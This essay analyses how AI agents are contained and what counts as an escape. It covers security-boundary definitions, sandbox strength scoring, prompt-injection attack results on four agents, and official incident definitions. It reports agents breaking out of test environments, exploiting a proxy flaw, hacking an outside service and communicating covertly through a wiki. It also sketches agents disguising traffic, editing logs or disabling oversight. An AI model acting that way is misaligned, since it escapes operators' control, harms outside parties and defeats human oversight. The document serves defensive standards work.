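Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018, lists the security boundaries that the company intends to repair when someone finds a way through them. The criteria define a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. When a researcher reports a flaw, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance if the flaw violates the purpose of a listed boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

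Microsoft's current list has ten boundaries, including those between virtual machines, between different users' data, and between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anything not on the list is not a boundary by default.

Microsoft also names some components that people commonly mistake for security boundaries. Windows Server Containers share a single kernel, and Microsoft does not intend them for customers who may attack each other. It recommends Hyper-V Isolated Containers for those customers. The separation between an administrator and the kernel is not a boundary either, because an administrator can already switch off security features.

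Microsoft treats some other protections as "defense-in-depth" features, which make an attack harder but have known limits. It does not promise to fix bypasses of these features. One is User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes. An older Microsoft page, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, states that bypassing this prompt is not a vulnerability because the prompt is not a security boundary.

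That reasoning matters for coding agents, many of which ask the user to approve risky commands. Such a prompt may well prevent accidents, but a vendor that followed Microsoft's approach would not call it a boundary. Agent vendors could publish a similar list for their sandboxes. Customers would then know which failures the vendor takes responsibility for fixing and which features they shouldn't depend on.

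The Windows list would be a poor containment standard for agents. An agent often runs under its user's account, and the user boundary only keeps that account away from other people's data. An agent that deleted all of its user's documents would probably cross none of the ten boundaries. Running it in an AppContainer, a restricted environment for Windows applications, would change this, because the AppContainer is on the list. Even then, Microsoft says only that it intends to fix flaws. It can make exceptions, and it has revised the list several times.

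### Can the operator list permitted flows in advance?

Anderson's table, the AC-4 rules and a block-by-default firewall all depend on someone writing down what the program may do. This is reasonable for payroll software, which does the same job every month, but people often use agents for jobs whose steps they don't know yet. Someone who asks an agent to compare prices for replacement boilers may not be able to name any of the websites it will need.

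The operator can choose a broad list, which lets the agent reach places it doesn't need, or a narrow one, which makes some jobs fail. Lampson openly accepted these failures. He wanted to be able to confine any program but did not promise that every program would still work.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* favours separate permissions for each skill. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that extends what an agent can do. A weather skill, for example, should not be able to read private emails. The paper warns that users tire of approving requests and tend to grant too much access, as they do on mobile phones. Among the agents it examined, even the security-focused IronClaw had only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools.

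The assumption therefore holds better for some uses than for others. A laboratory that sets a hacking exercise knows, or could find out, which machines the exercise requires, but the buyer of a general assistant doesn't know which machines its tasks will require. A standard could reasonably require the laboratory to provide a complete list and the buyer only to limit the most dangerous actions, such as payments and deletions.

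### Is the program looking for a way out?

The older traditions allowed for harmful software. Anderson and Lampson both planned for deliberate attack, and Anderson criticised designers who treated every apparent violation as an accident. The assumption that software is harmless remains in narrower places, such as Windows Server Containers and Common Criteria evaluations that treat users as cooperative.

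Agents change the kind of search for weaknesses that a boundary has to withstand. A conventional malicious program mostly tries what its author thought of beforehand. An agent can read the error message from a failed attempt, form an idea about the cause and try something else, much as Anderson's malicious user would, but it can keep going for longer without rest. It may do this simply because the boundary blocks the goal it was given.

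Covert channels are a partial exception, because they normally need someone outside who knows how to read the signal, and a lone agent usually has no such partner. Several agents working together could act as both sender and receiver, and OpenAI's agents found their own way to communicate through an old wiki. Tests that confine one agent at a time could miss this kind of communication.

### Are authorised connections harmless?

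Anderson already doubted this assumption in 1972. Networked computers tended to accept each other's messages as valid, on the questionable ground that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network. He had no solution and recommended more research.

Gligor goes further and concludes that looking for covert channels makes no sense under a discretionary policy, where users decide who may see their own data. A program that secretly works for somebody else doesn't need covert channels there. It can send the user's data out through ordinary, permitted requests, and the operating system cannot determine whether the user wanted this. Only a mandatory policy, which neither the user nor the user's programs can override, can confine such a program.

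Most personal agents are in this position. An agent with access to its user's email account can reveal anything it has read by sending an ordinary message, so there is no point in measuring how much it could leak by varying the load on the processor. A mandatory rule, which neither the user nor the model can override, might prevent the agent from emailing anyone outside the company after it has opened a confidential file. Such a rule would sometimes block messages that the user wanted to send.

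### The reply from operating systems

Operating systems have confined hostile code for decades, and web browsers run programs from strangers every day without worrying most users. Someone might therefore object that none of this is new, and that if an agent is just another untrusted program, engineers already know how to contain it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the most detailed version of this argument. It compares the model to an untrusted user, its tools to the requests that programs make of the operating system, and the harness to the kernel. A good operating system stays secure whatever its users do. On this view, the harness should likewise enforce its rules even if someone has tricked the model, so it hardly matters whether the model itself is trying to escape.

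The paper tests the argument with 16 attacks on four popular open-source agents that run on their users' own machines. Some attacks arrived as chat messages and others as malicious skills. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which was reset before every attack, and monitoring inside the operating system showed what had actually happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

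| Agent | Successful attacks, out of those that applied | Successful attacks on the sandbox, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 |

The right-hand column supports the reply. The sandbox attacks included stealing credentials and overwriting the agent's own code. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of the five attacks, while the other systems stopped most or all of them with familiar techniques. Nanobot's core loop also has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, so a person could plausibly read all of it, as Anderson wanted.

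Sandboxes gave much less protection against misuse of permitted connections. In all four agents, an attacker could get the agent to message a stranger, even though the designs expected agents only to reply to people who had contacted them. In all four, one user could also extract another user's data. The paper attributes both results to missing protections that operating systems already have. That explanation may be right for the second result, since operating systems routinely separate users. Deciding whom an agent should write to is harder if its job includes writing to new people.

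Another difference, which seems more fundamental, is that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Modern processors can mark areas of memory as data, so that nothing stored there runs as a program. A model has no equivalent and reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a web page may work as a command. The paper identifies no widely adopted solution and recommends checks outside the model.

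The experiment is also a limited test of containment, because the attacks were simple, direct and devised by outsiders. The results do not show how these sandboxes would hold up against a strong model that spent hours looking for a flaw. Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, a mid-sized open model. When the researchers switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked without changes to the prompts. OpenClaw's technical barriers were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the model's behaviour, which a reference monitor is not supposed to depend on.

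## What qualifies as a sandbox, and how strong it is

Vendors and laboratories use the word "sandbox" for barriers of very different strength. georgebuilds complains in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that one team means a Docker container, another a small virtual machine, and a third a folder that programs can read but not change. Any of these would meet a standard that only required agents to run in a sandbox, so the standard needs a minimum definition and probably some measure of strength.

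### Something has to enforce the limit

A prompt telling an agent not to use the internet does not enforce that restriction. TechTarget quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance as saying that "instruction is not containment". The experience of NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, supports him. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that attackers routinely get round guardrails written as prompts and guardrails that use a second model to judge the agent's behaviour. Anthropic similarly describes containment as controlling what an agent can do, rather than supervising what it does.

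Some technical measures fail for the same reason. For example, an operator can set an environment variable to route programs' web traffic through a filter. Most programs use this setting, but one that ignores it connects directly.

The limit also has to be switched on. GitLab, which hosts software projects, offers a sandbox for its coding agents that needs certain software and permissions on the machine. If any of these is missing, the agent runs without the sandbox and the job log shows a warning. GitLab later added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead, though it can't guarantee isolation when a customer supplies its own container image.

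A reasonable minimum definition of a sandbox is an environment in which something outside the program's control enforces a declared limit on what the program can reach. This is a low bar because it doesn't specify how hard the limit must be to break.

### The definition in *AI Sandboxes*

Singh and colleagues define an AI sandbox much more strictly, as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. The environment can be simulated, virtual or a supervised part of the real world. Their definition covers the whole experiment around the system, so a container alone would not qualify.

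One example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The system under test is the robot's controller. Its environment is a computer model of a warehouse plus a real gripper with a real load, and the boundary is a separated network and a guarded work area. Monitors record the gripper's force and the timing of commands. The intervention is a safety relay that trips if the force goes too high. The evidence is the recorded data, the controller's version and the gripper's calibration. Without the calibration, even a complete record of the forces might not show that the grip was safe. Some risk remains because the test includes no contact with people.

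This definition suits a laboratory that wants to draw conclusions from a test, but is too narrow for a general containment standard. A company's coding agent that does ordinary work in a locked-down virtual machine isn't being tested, so the virtual machine would not count as an AI sandbox. The evidence requirement also excludes barriers that work, such as SideKernel, the sandbox for Apple computers, which confines an agent but does not record which outside addresses it contacts.

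Making evidence part of the definition of a sandbox could also create a loophole. If a rule required operators to report every crossing from a sandbox, a laboratory that had kept no logs could argue that it never had a sandbox and so had nothing to report. To avoid this, a standard could define a sandbox by its barrier and make record-keeping a separate duty.

In another respect, the definition may be too broad, because Singh and colleagues intend it to cover regulated field trials. For example, a firm might test a driverless car on public roads, with full logs and a safety driver who can brake. The trial has monitoring, intervention and evidence, but nothing separates the car from pedestrians. Testing an agent on the live internet while an engineer watches is similar. Singh and colleagues exclude environments without a meaningful boundary, so they might reject an especially open trial, but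 they don't say how much isolation is enough. "Supervised trial" would be a clearer name for these cases, since the protection comes mostly from a person reacting in time.

### What each kind of isolation still trusts

Every sandbox relies on some component that the program inside shares with the world outside. If that component fails, the separation fails too.

| Type of isolation | What it separates | What it still trusts |
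|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | One program from chosen files, devices and network connections | The host's kernel, which enforces the rules |
| Container | A program's files, processes and network settings from those of other programs | The host's kernel, and the software that starts containers |
| Small virtual machine | A guest system with its own kernel from the host | The hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, and the physical hardware |
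| Full virtual machine | The same, with a fuller imitation of a computer | The hypervisor, including more imitation devices, and the physical hardware |
| Physically separate network | A group of machines from all outside networks | The people, storage devices and equipment that move in and out |

Process restrictions, such as Apple's Seatbelt and Microsoft's AppContainer, are the lightest option. They let a program run on the normal operating system but refuse some of its requests. As with containers, the program still uses the host's kernel, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that any code in either kind of sandbox can attack that kernel directly. This matters more for agents than for most software because agents routinely write and run new code.

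The software that starts containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a flaw in runc, a widely used program, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. The paper also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a capture-the-flag test, where success generally means obtaining a planted secret. It reports that capable models could find and exploit known container weaknesses.

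In a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. A small virtual machine leaves out most of the emulated hardware, such as graphics cards and disk drives, so it starts faster and exposes less hypervisor code to attack. Google's gVisor is an intermediate design that puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but considers it potentially weaker than full virtualisation. NVIDIA also says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the delay from calling the model, so speed may be a poor reason to choose a container for an agent.

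A physically separate network, or air gap, has no connection to the outside. An official at Australia's ASD described it, in the context of critical infrastructure, as being able to "fully disconnect from external network connectivity" (iTnews, *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*). After the attack on Hugging Face, security experts told the trade magazine CRN that tests of the models most capable at hacking may need an air gap, because ordinary network restrictions had not stopped OpenAI's agents (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

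An air gap is awkward for AI agents, however, because the model usually runs in a vendor's data centre, and connecting to it would break the gap. The laboratory therefore has to run the model on the isolated network, which puts the weights alongside the agent's commands. An agent that broke out of its container might then be closer to the weights than in the usual design, so the laboratory would still need a strong barrier between the container and the weights.

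### Seven layers and five strengths

These types of isolation mostly separate the agent from the computer it runs on. They don't determine which websites the agent can contact or which passwords it can read. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and credentials the agent can read, which gives users a false sense of security.

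The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which TechRadar dates to March 2026, therefore scores seven layers separately:

1. Compute isolation: what separates the agent from the host?
2. Resource limits: can the agent use up the processor, memory or disk?
3. Filesystem boundary: what can it read, write or delete?
4. Network boundary: what can it communicate with?
5. Credential management: can it see or leak secrets?
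6. Action governance: can it carry out destructive operations?
7. Observability and audit: can anyone see what it did?

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement. At 1, enforcement is cooperative, as with an environment variable that a program can ignore. At 2, software enforces the limit, and the program cannot bypass it from inside, though an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in force. At 4, the protection is structural, meaning the thing the agent might misuse isn't there. For example, a virtual machine with no network device has no network connection.

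A second score, from 0 to 3, measures granularity. An on/off switch for the network scores 1, an allowlist scores 2, and separate policies for each resource score 3. The taxonomy also lists the platforms each product runs on.

In published scores, a product can be strong in one layer and weak in another. E2B, the service that rents out small virtual machines, scores 4 for strength in each of its first three layers but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment. E2B has no action governance. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on a user's own computer, scores 3 for its network boundary but only 1 for credentials.

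Since no product does well at every layer, georgebuilds recommends stacking them and taking the higher score at each layer. Adding nono to Claude Code, for instance, raises the credential score from 1 to 3. The higher score is accurate only if both products cover the same programs. NVIDIA notes that many agent tools sandbox just the command line, while add-ons and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) run outside the sandbox. If one product protects the command line and another protects the add-ons, an attacker can choose the weaker route, so the lower score applies.

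### A total score or a minimum for each layer

Two invented products show the problem with a total.

| Layer | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 3 | 2 |
| Resource limits | 2 | 2 |
| Filesystem boundary | 3 | 2 |
| Network boundary | 1 | 2 |
| Credential management | 2 | 2 |
| Action governance | 1 | 2 |
| Observability and audit | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

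Both products would pass a standard that required an average of 2. But Product A has only cooperative enforcement at the network layer, so an agent that ignored the request to use the filter could send a customer database anywhere on the internet. Product A's stronger compute isolation would not help, because the agent would not need to attack the host. Product A's controls on destructive actions are also only cooperative.

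The taxonomy has a rule for this case. As the chief executive of Coder explains in TechRadar, the threat of data theft counts as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers each score at least 2. Product A fails because it scores 3, 1 and 2, while Product B passes. Of four real products that georgebuilds lists, nono passes, but E2B, Claude Code and Leash fail because of their credential scores. Ranking by total score would put E2B above Claude Code, with 16 points to 14 if a missing score counts as zero, even though both fail the rule.

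Totals also have a mathematical problem. The scores rank kinds of enforcement, but nobody has shown that moving from 1 to 2 improves security by as much as moving from 3 to 4, so adding the scores has no clear meaning.

Singh and colleagues offer a better principle, which they call a weakest-link rule. They apply it to evidence rather than barriers: a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. The same reasoning works for the seven layers. If a claim c depends on a set of layers N(c), and s_i is the strength of layer i, then

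strength of c ≤ the smallest s_i among the layers in N(c).

Product A's limit is 1 and Product B's is 2 for the claim "this agent cannot send our data out". Compute isolation matters most for the claim "this agent cannot take over the host", and Product A may well be the better choice there.

A standard should therefore set minimum scores, but the same minimum for every layer would be too rigid. OpenAI deliberately removed its models' guardrails for the July test to measure what they could do, so the Coder executive scores the test's action governance at 0 or 1. A universal minimum of 2 would rule out such a test however well the laboratory isolated it. The data-theft rule can also be too strict. A machine with no network device scores 4 at the network layer, and an agent on it can't send a secret anywhere while it runs, even if the machine's credential score is 1. A standard would do better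 to name the threats an operator must address, set minimums for the relevant layers, and accept a lower score where another layer removes the danger. Totals could still help a buyer compare products that had passed.

### What the scores leave out

The strength score describes the kind of enforcement, but a well-enforced rule may still be a bad one. Rashidi cites a project called ShellSieve, which tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects and found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Software could enforce such a list perfectly and still let most harmful commands through.

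The scores also aren't tied to a particular attacker, so they can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. In late 2026, UK AISI found that two newer OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network wasn't a sandbox, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, but a sandbox score could similarly become outdated when newer models appear.

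The Coder executive notes that most of the published scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. Academic research does not yet make up for the lack of tests. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on a shared test. The definitions also leave room for some disagreement. The Coder executive lists a credential proxy, which holds a secret on the agent's behalf, as an example of strength 4, but georgebuilds scores nono's proxy as a 3.

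He also identifies two omissions from the seven layers. First, no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop or the automatic replacement of stolen credentials. Second, the observability layer covers whether logs exist and how easily someone could tamper with them, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. In a fast-moving incident, even a perfect log may be of little use if nobody reads it for days.

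### Internet access and permitted exits

UK AISI left the internet open to its agents so they would have the tools an attacker would have, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. After the incident that followed, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and by October it could resume most of its work.

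Whether the original environment was a sandbox depends on what it was supposed to protect. It could have kept the agents away from the institute's own computers, which is the purpose of SideKernel's south boundary, but it did little to protect strangers on the internet, which is the purpose of the north boundary. A standard could require operators to say whom or what a sandbox protects. An operator who called such a test "sandboxed" would then have to add "from our own network only". An environment with unrestricted internet access would score 0 at the network layer, regardless of its virtual machine.

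An environment with one permitted exit can still be a sandbox in both directions, and most useful agents need at least one exit. The service at the exit becomes part of the barrier. OpenAI's July test had one approved route out, through a proxy, and the Coder executive estimates its network strength at 2. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and got through.

GitLab says that every service on an allowlist adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, including the host computer and the customer's GitLab site, and administrators can add more.

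The length of an allowlist can therefore be misleading. Two test networks might each permit a connection to only one server, used for downloading software libraries. In the first network, the server fetches new libraries from the internet on demand. In the second, it has no outside connection, and an engineer updates it from a disk every week. Both allowlists have one entry, but an agent that took over the server could reach the internet only from the first network. Lampson's transitivity rule would treat them differently for the same reason. A standard should take into account what each permitted service can reach, and require the service to be at least as strong as the barrier it passes through.

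### The advice from ASD and NVIDIA

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models and agents or that plan to use them in cyber defence. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use. NVIDIA's guidance is mainly about everyday use, where a developer uses a coding agent on a work computer.

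NVIDIA's main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a code repository. Its red team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network access except to known-good locations.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its workspace, the folder it is working in.
- Block it from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

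The last of these matters because hooks and other add-ons often run outside the sandbox and take their instructions from configuration files. An agent that can edit such a file could cause a command to run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA does not let the user approve these edits through the agent's software, so the user has to make them by hand.

NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, because a coding tool that inspects a command cannot control other programs the command starts. It also recommends a separate kernel, limits on reading files outside the workspace, and regular deletion of old sandboxes, which can accumulate secrets and code from earlier projects.

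ASD's key actions begin with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. ASD then advises organisations to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. Operators should also rehearse an emergency shutdown and be able to isolate systems or stop a test. This advice partly fills the gap that the Coder executive found in the taxonomy. Neither of NVIDIA's lists of controls includes an emergency stop or logging, perhaps because a developer can usually close the program. ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

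Both recommend short-lived credentials, and NVIDIA suggests keeping them where the agent can't directly access them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), the technology chief of the consultancy KloudStax explains how these protections differ. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful. A proxy that adds the credential to each request stops the agent from leaking it. Neither protection prevents an agent from misusing its legitimate access, and neither does holding a signing key in a cryptographic module.

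Shared credentials can also connect environments that normally have no network link. If a test system and a live system accept the same password, an agent that finds it in the test system can log in to the live system once it has a route there. ASD (2026) added a control to its security manual that recommends unique credentials for each application, with none shared between testing and production.

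ASD uses "harness" in two senses. In its November guidance, an "AI testing harness" is all the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around a test. Elsewhere, ASD uses "harness" in the usual sense, to mean the software around a model. A contract that made a vendor responsible for "securing the harness" could therefore cover either one program or the entire test environment.

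## When a boundary crossing counts as an escape

An operator that has declared a boundary and built a sandbox to enforce it still needs to know which events count as failures. A standard could use at least five tests to decide:

- The crossing test: the agent's action reached or changed something outside the declared boundary.
- The defeated-control test: the agent bypassed, disabled or broke a technical control that was in force and would otherwise have stopped it.
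- The scope test: the agent did something that its operator had neither instructed nor permitted.
- The intent test: the agent acted in order to get past the boundary.
- The harm test: the agent's action caused loss or damage to someone.

A museum might use an agent to correct the dates in its online catalogue. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a proxy lets it contact only a store of photographs and the catalogue database, which also holds the museum's loan records. A test for escapes gives a false positive if it counts an event as an escape when the museum has no reason to treat it as a failure of containment, and a false negative if it misses an event that the museum ought to investigate.

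### Crossings and defeated controls

Suppose a contractor turns off the proxy for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. That night the agent sends the loan records to an online translation service. This event counts under the crossing test, and it should, because the records have left the museum regardless of the cause.

But the test is only as good as the declared boundary. If the photograph store moves to a new address and nobody updates the museum's list, the agent crosses the boundary the next time it fetches a picture. The museum also has to decide which kinds of limit the boundary includes. Singh and colleagues treat an AI sandbox's boundary as a combination of technical, physical, data, operational and governance limits. An agent that copied a lender's home address into a public caption would break the data limit while staying within the technical one.

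A purely technical crossing test would miss the deletion of the loan records, because the database is inside the boundary. It would also miss harm that builds up through a series of individually permitted actions, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, warned NIST that an agent can cause. For example, the museum's agent might publish harmless-looking captions that together would help a thief, by giving the room where a painting hangs, the week when that room closes for repairs, and the name of the firm doing the work.

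The defeated-control test separates an agent that finds a flaw in the proxy from one that goes out while the proxy is off. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "exploit-driven escape" and "misconfiguration-enabled exposure". It classes OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as the first and the incidents at Anthropic and Google as the second. The museum can use this distinction to decide what to repair. If the agent broke a working proxy, the museum needs a stronger one, but a stronger proxy would not have helped on the night nobody had switched it on.

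The defeated-control test does not count that night as an escape, though, and some people use the word more broadly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI laboratory whose operator lists sandbox misconfiguration among the conditions in which escapes could occur. It can also be unclear whether an agent has defeated a control. If the agent logs in to another museum's server with a password it found in a public file, the login check has worked as designed.

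The test gives a false positive if the museum asks the agent to attack the proxy to see whether the proxy holds, because an agent that defeats the control has only done its job. Escape benchmarks work in much the same way. Rashidi describes them as measuring whether an agent can break out of or subvert "its intended execution boundary" when it has the opportunity. SandboxEscapeBench plants misconfigurations, excessive privileges and kernel flaws for agents to find. A high break-out rate shows that an agent can escape, but not whether it would do so unasked. RedCode, another benchmark in Rashidi's survey, comes closer to measuring willingness. Across more than 4,000 cases and 19 models, agents were more likely to refuse risky operating-system actions than to refuse subtly buggy code.

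### Task scope and harm

The scope test covers the deletion of the loan records. The agent might decide that some are duplicates and remove them, using access the museum gave it to correct dates. No barrier would have failed, but nobody had asked the agent to work on the loan records.

Taken literally, the scope test also counts it as an escape when an agent corrects a painter's misspelled name while changing a date. A standard would need a threshold to exclude such trivial cases. Vague instructions cause the opposite error, a missed escape. If the museum tells the agent to "finish the catalogue by Friday, using whatever you need", it has arguably permitted the agent to take photographs from another museum's private server. The other museum has not permitted this, but the test depends only on what the operator wants.

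Under a harm test, the misspelled name and the moved photograph store would not count as escapes. The deletion would count if, for example, it led the museum to return a painting to the wrong owner. But the test would also count losses that have nothing to do with containment. For example, a curator might give the agent a wrong date, the agent might enter it, and a buyer who relied on it might pay far too much for a similar painting.

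Counting a crossing as an escape only if it causes harm is also risky. An agent could gain an administrator's access to another museum's network, look around and leave without changing anything. Most security teams would treat that as a serious breach. According to Eurasia Review, investigators found no real-world harm from the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July tests, so a harm test would have missed all of them.

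### What "meant to" could mean in a model

The intent test is probably closest to how people ordinarily use the word "escape". They wouldn't say a prisoner had escaped if a court released him by mistake. The test works well for an agent that disguises its next request as a photograph download after the proxy refuses one. Doing that is different from following a redirect to the store's new address, even though both cross the boundary.

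On its own, the test would count it as an escape when an agent tried a blocked dictionary site once, met a refusal and went back to work, because the agent meant to get out even though the boundary held. The test would also miss an agent that broke into a real auction house's website because someone had told it that everything it could reach was a mock-up. Raftari cites press reports that Google gave a similar explanation for its own incident, saying Gemini believed the websites were within its test.

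"Meant to" is ambiguous. An agent that needs a painter's birth date might go around the proxy only because it is in the way, with no interest in being outside. An agent might instead want to be outside, for example to keep running after the museum switches it off. The second is more alarming, but Raftari argues that a system can cause severe harm by persistently pursuing a narrow goal, even without a broad hostile aim.

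Investigators have several kinds of evidence about intent, all imperfect. One is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it acts. Raftari warns that these traces are incomplete and may not reflect what drove the action. A line such as "this must be part of the exercise" could express a belief or rationalise something the model was going to do anyway. Anthropic identified "motivated reasoning" as one of the problems in its own incidents.

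The agent's conduct may be better evidence. Disguising its traffic or editing a log suggests that the agent was avoiding a limit, while stopping as soon as it recognises a real target suggests that it was not. Repeated attempts are harder to interpret, because a badly written harness could be retrying a failed request.

Investigators could also run the museum's task again with a permitted source for the birth date. If the agent then stayed inside, it probably left the first time only because it needed the date. However, participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. One repeat would therefore prove little, and investigators might need hundreds.

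There are good reasons for a rule not to depend on the agent's intent. The operator holds most of the evidence and may prefer to call a crossing an accident. Experiments to establish intent can also take weeks, whereas somebody has to decide within minutes whether to shut the agent down. Raftari proposes that "effects matter more than stated intent" and wants monitors to judge an agent's tool calls, destinations, privilege changes and data movements, however innocent its reasoning looks. Prasakis does not require intent for an escape either, since he describes OpenAI's agents as escaping and "inadvertently" hacking Hugging Face.

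Intent still matters when deciding what to fix. If an agent knowingly bypassed the proxy, its developer may need to change the model's training, but if the agent believed a false briefing, the museum needs to correct the briefing. A standard could therefore leave intent out of the definition but require operators to investigate it afterwards.

### The "SI control incident", word by word

The most detailed official definition so far, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), leaves out the model's intent. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published the document on 16 October. An executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" ("SI") in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

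In an SI control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the "intended task scope" or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

The agencies do not define "significant" and, for now, ask each operator to set its own criteria. They say severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a scoring method to future work. The museum can safely ignore the corrected spelling, but two laboratories could reach different conclusions about an agent that opened one forbidden file. Grammatically, "significant" describes the action rather than its result, so an agent that gained administrator access and changed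 nothing could still qualify.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. Lawyers writing in National Law Review call this the critical qualifier, but it excludes little by itself because an agent chooses most of its steps without instructions. In research by BeyondTrust, an identity security company, coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, according to Lebanon24's Arabic-language article *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. That is almost ten commands per request, and presumably nobody had asked for most of them individually. An incident differs from ordinary work because the action compromised a limit.

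The phrase "explicit or implicit policies" means that the museum need not have written "do not delete loan records" for the deletion to count. This is useful because nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. But it also gives the operator some freedom to decide afterwards what its policy was, so a laboratory that wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could deny that the limit had existed. The agencies reduce this problem by asking operators to give each agent clear instructions about its task scope and any restrictions, which would leave fewer policies implicit.

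The phrase "task scope" brings the scope test into the definition, which also protects human oversight. If the museum's agent corrected every date and then switched off the log that staff used to check its work, it could cause a control incident without gaining access to anything new. Measures that serve some other purpose are harder to classify. For example, the agent might disable the museum's antivirus program because it slowed the catalogue down. The museum installed that program to keep out outsiders' malware, not to limit or supervise the agent. An implicit policy against tampering with security software would probably cover the case, but the museum would have to rely on that interpretation.

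An agent with a legitimate account and no technical restrictions could cause a control incident by making a payment it was not supposed to make, because the definition does not mention a sandbox, a network or a boundary. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, moving physical machinery, contacting outside parties, and exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. What happened on the night the museum's proxy was off could therefore qualify, although it would not under the defeated-control test.

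An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent's single attempt to reach the blocked dictionary might qualify. The contractor's mistake might also qualify, even if the agent had done nothing that night, because the definition does not require the agent to have acted.

This could produce many near-misses. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If so, almost any gap around a capable agent creates a foreseeable risk. Reporting near-misses is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA, so operators can choose which ones to report. Eurasia Review argues that reports should have a common structure covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Organisations in different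 countries could then compare them.

### The AI as source or target

Incident responders have traditionally treated a computer system as the thing under attack. In abstracts NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services proposed rethinking each phase of incident response for cases where the "asset under attack" is a model or an autonomous agent. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described other possible roles for AI, such as writing more convincing phishing messages for an attacker. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divided NIST's work into attacks on AI and misuse or malfunction, and defined the scope of the first by cybersecurity and the second by harm.

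The October definition doesn't fit neatly into either half, because it requires neither an attack nor harm. In a footnote, the agencies compare it with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If the museum's agent broke into an auction house's systems, that would be both. An unauthorised purchase by the agent through the museum's own account might be only a control incident. If a thief stole the model's weights from the vendor, that would be only a cybersecurity incident.

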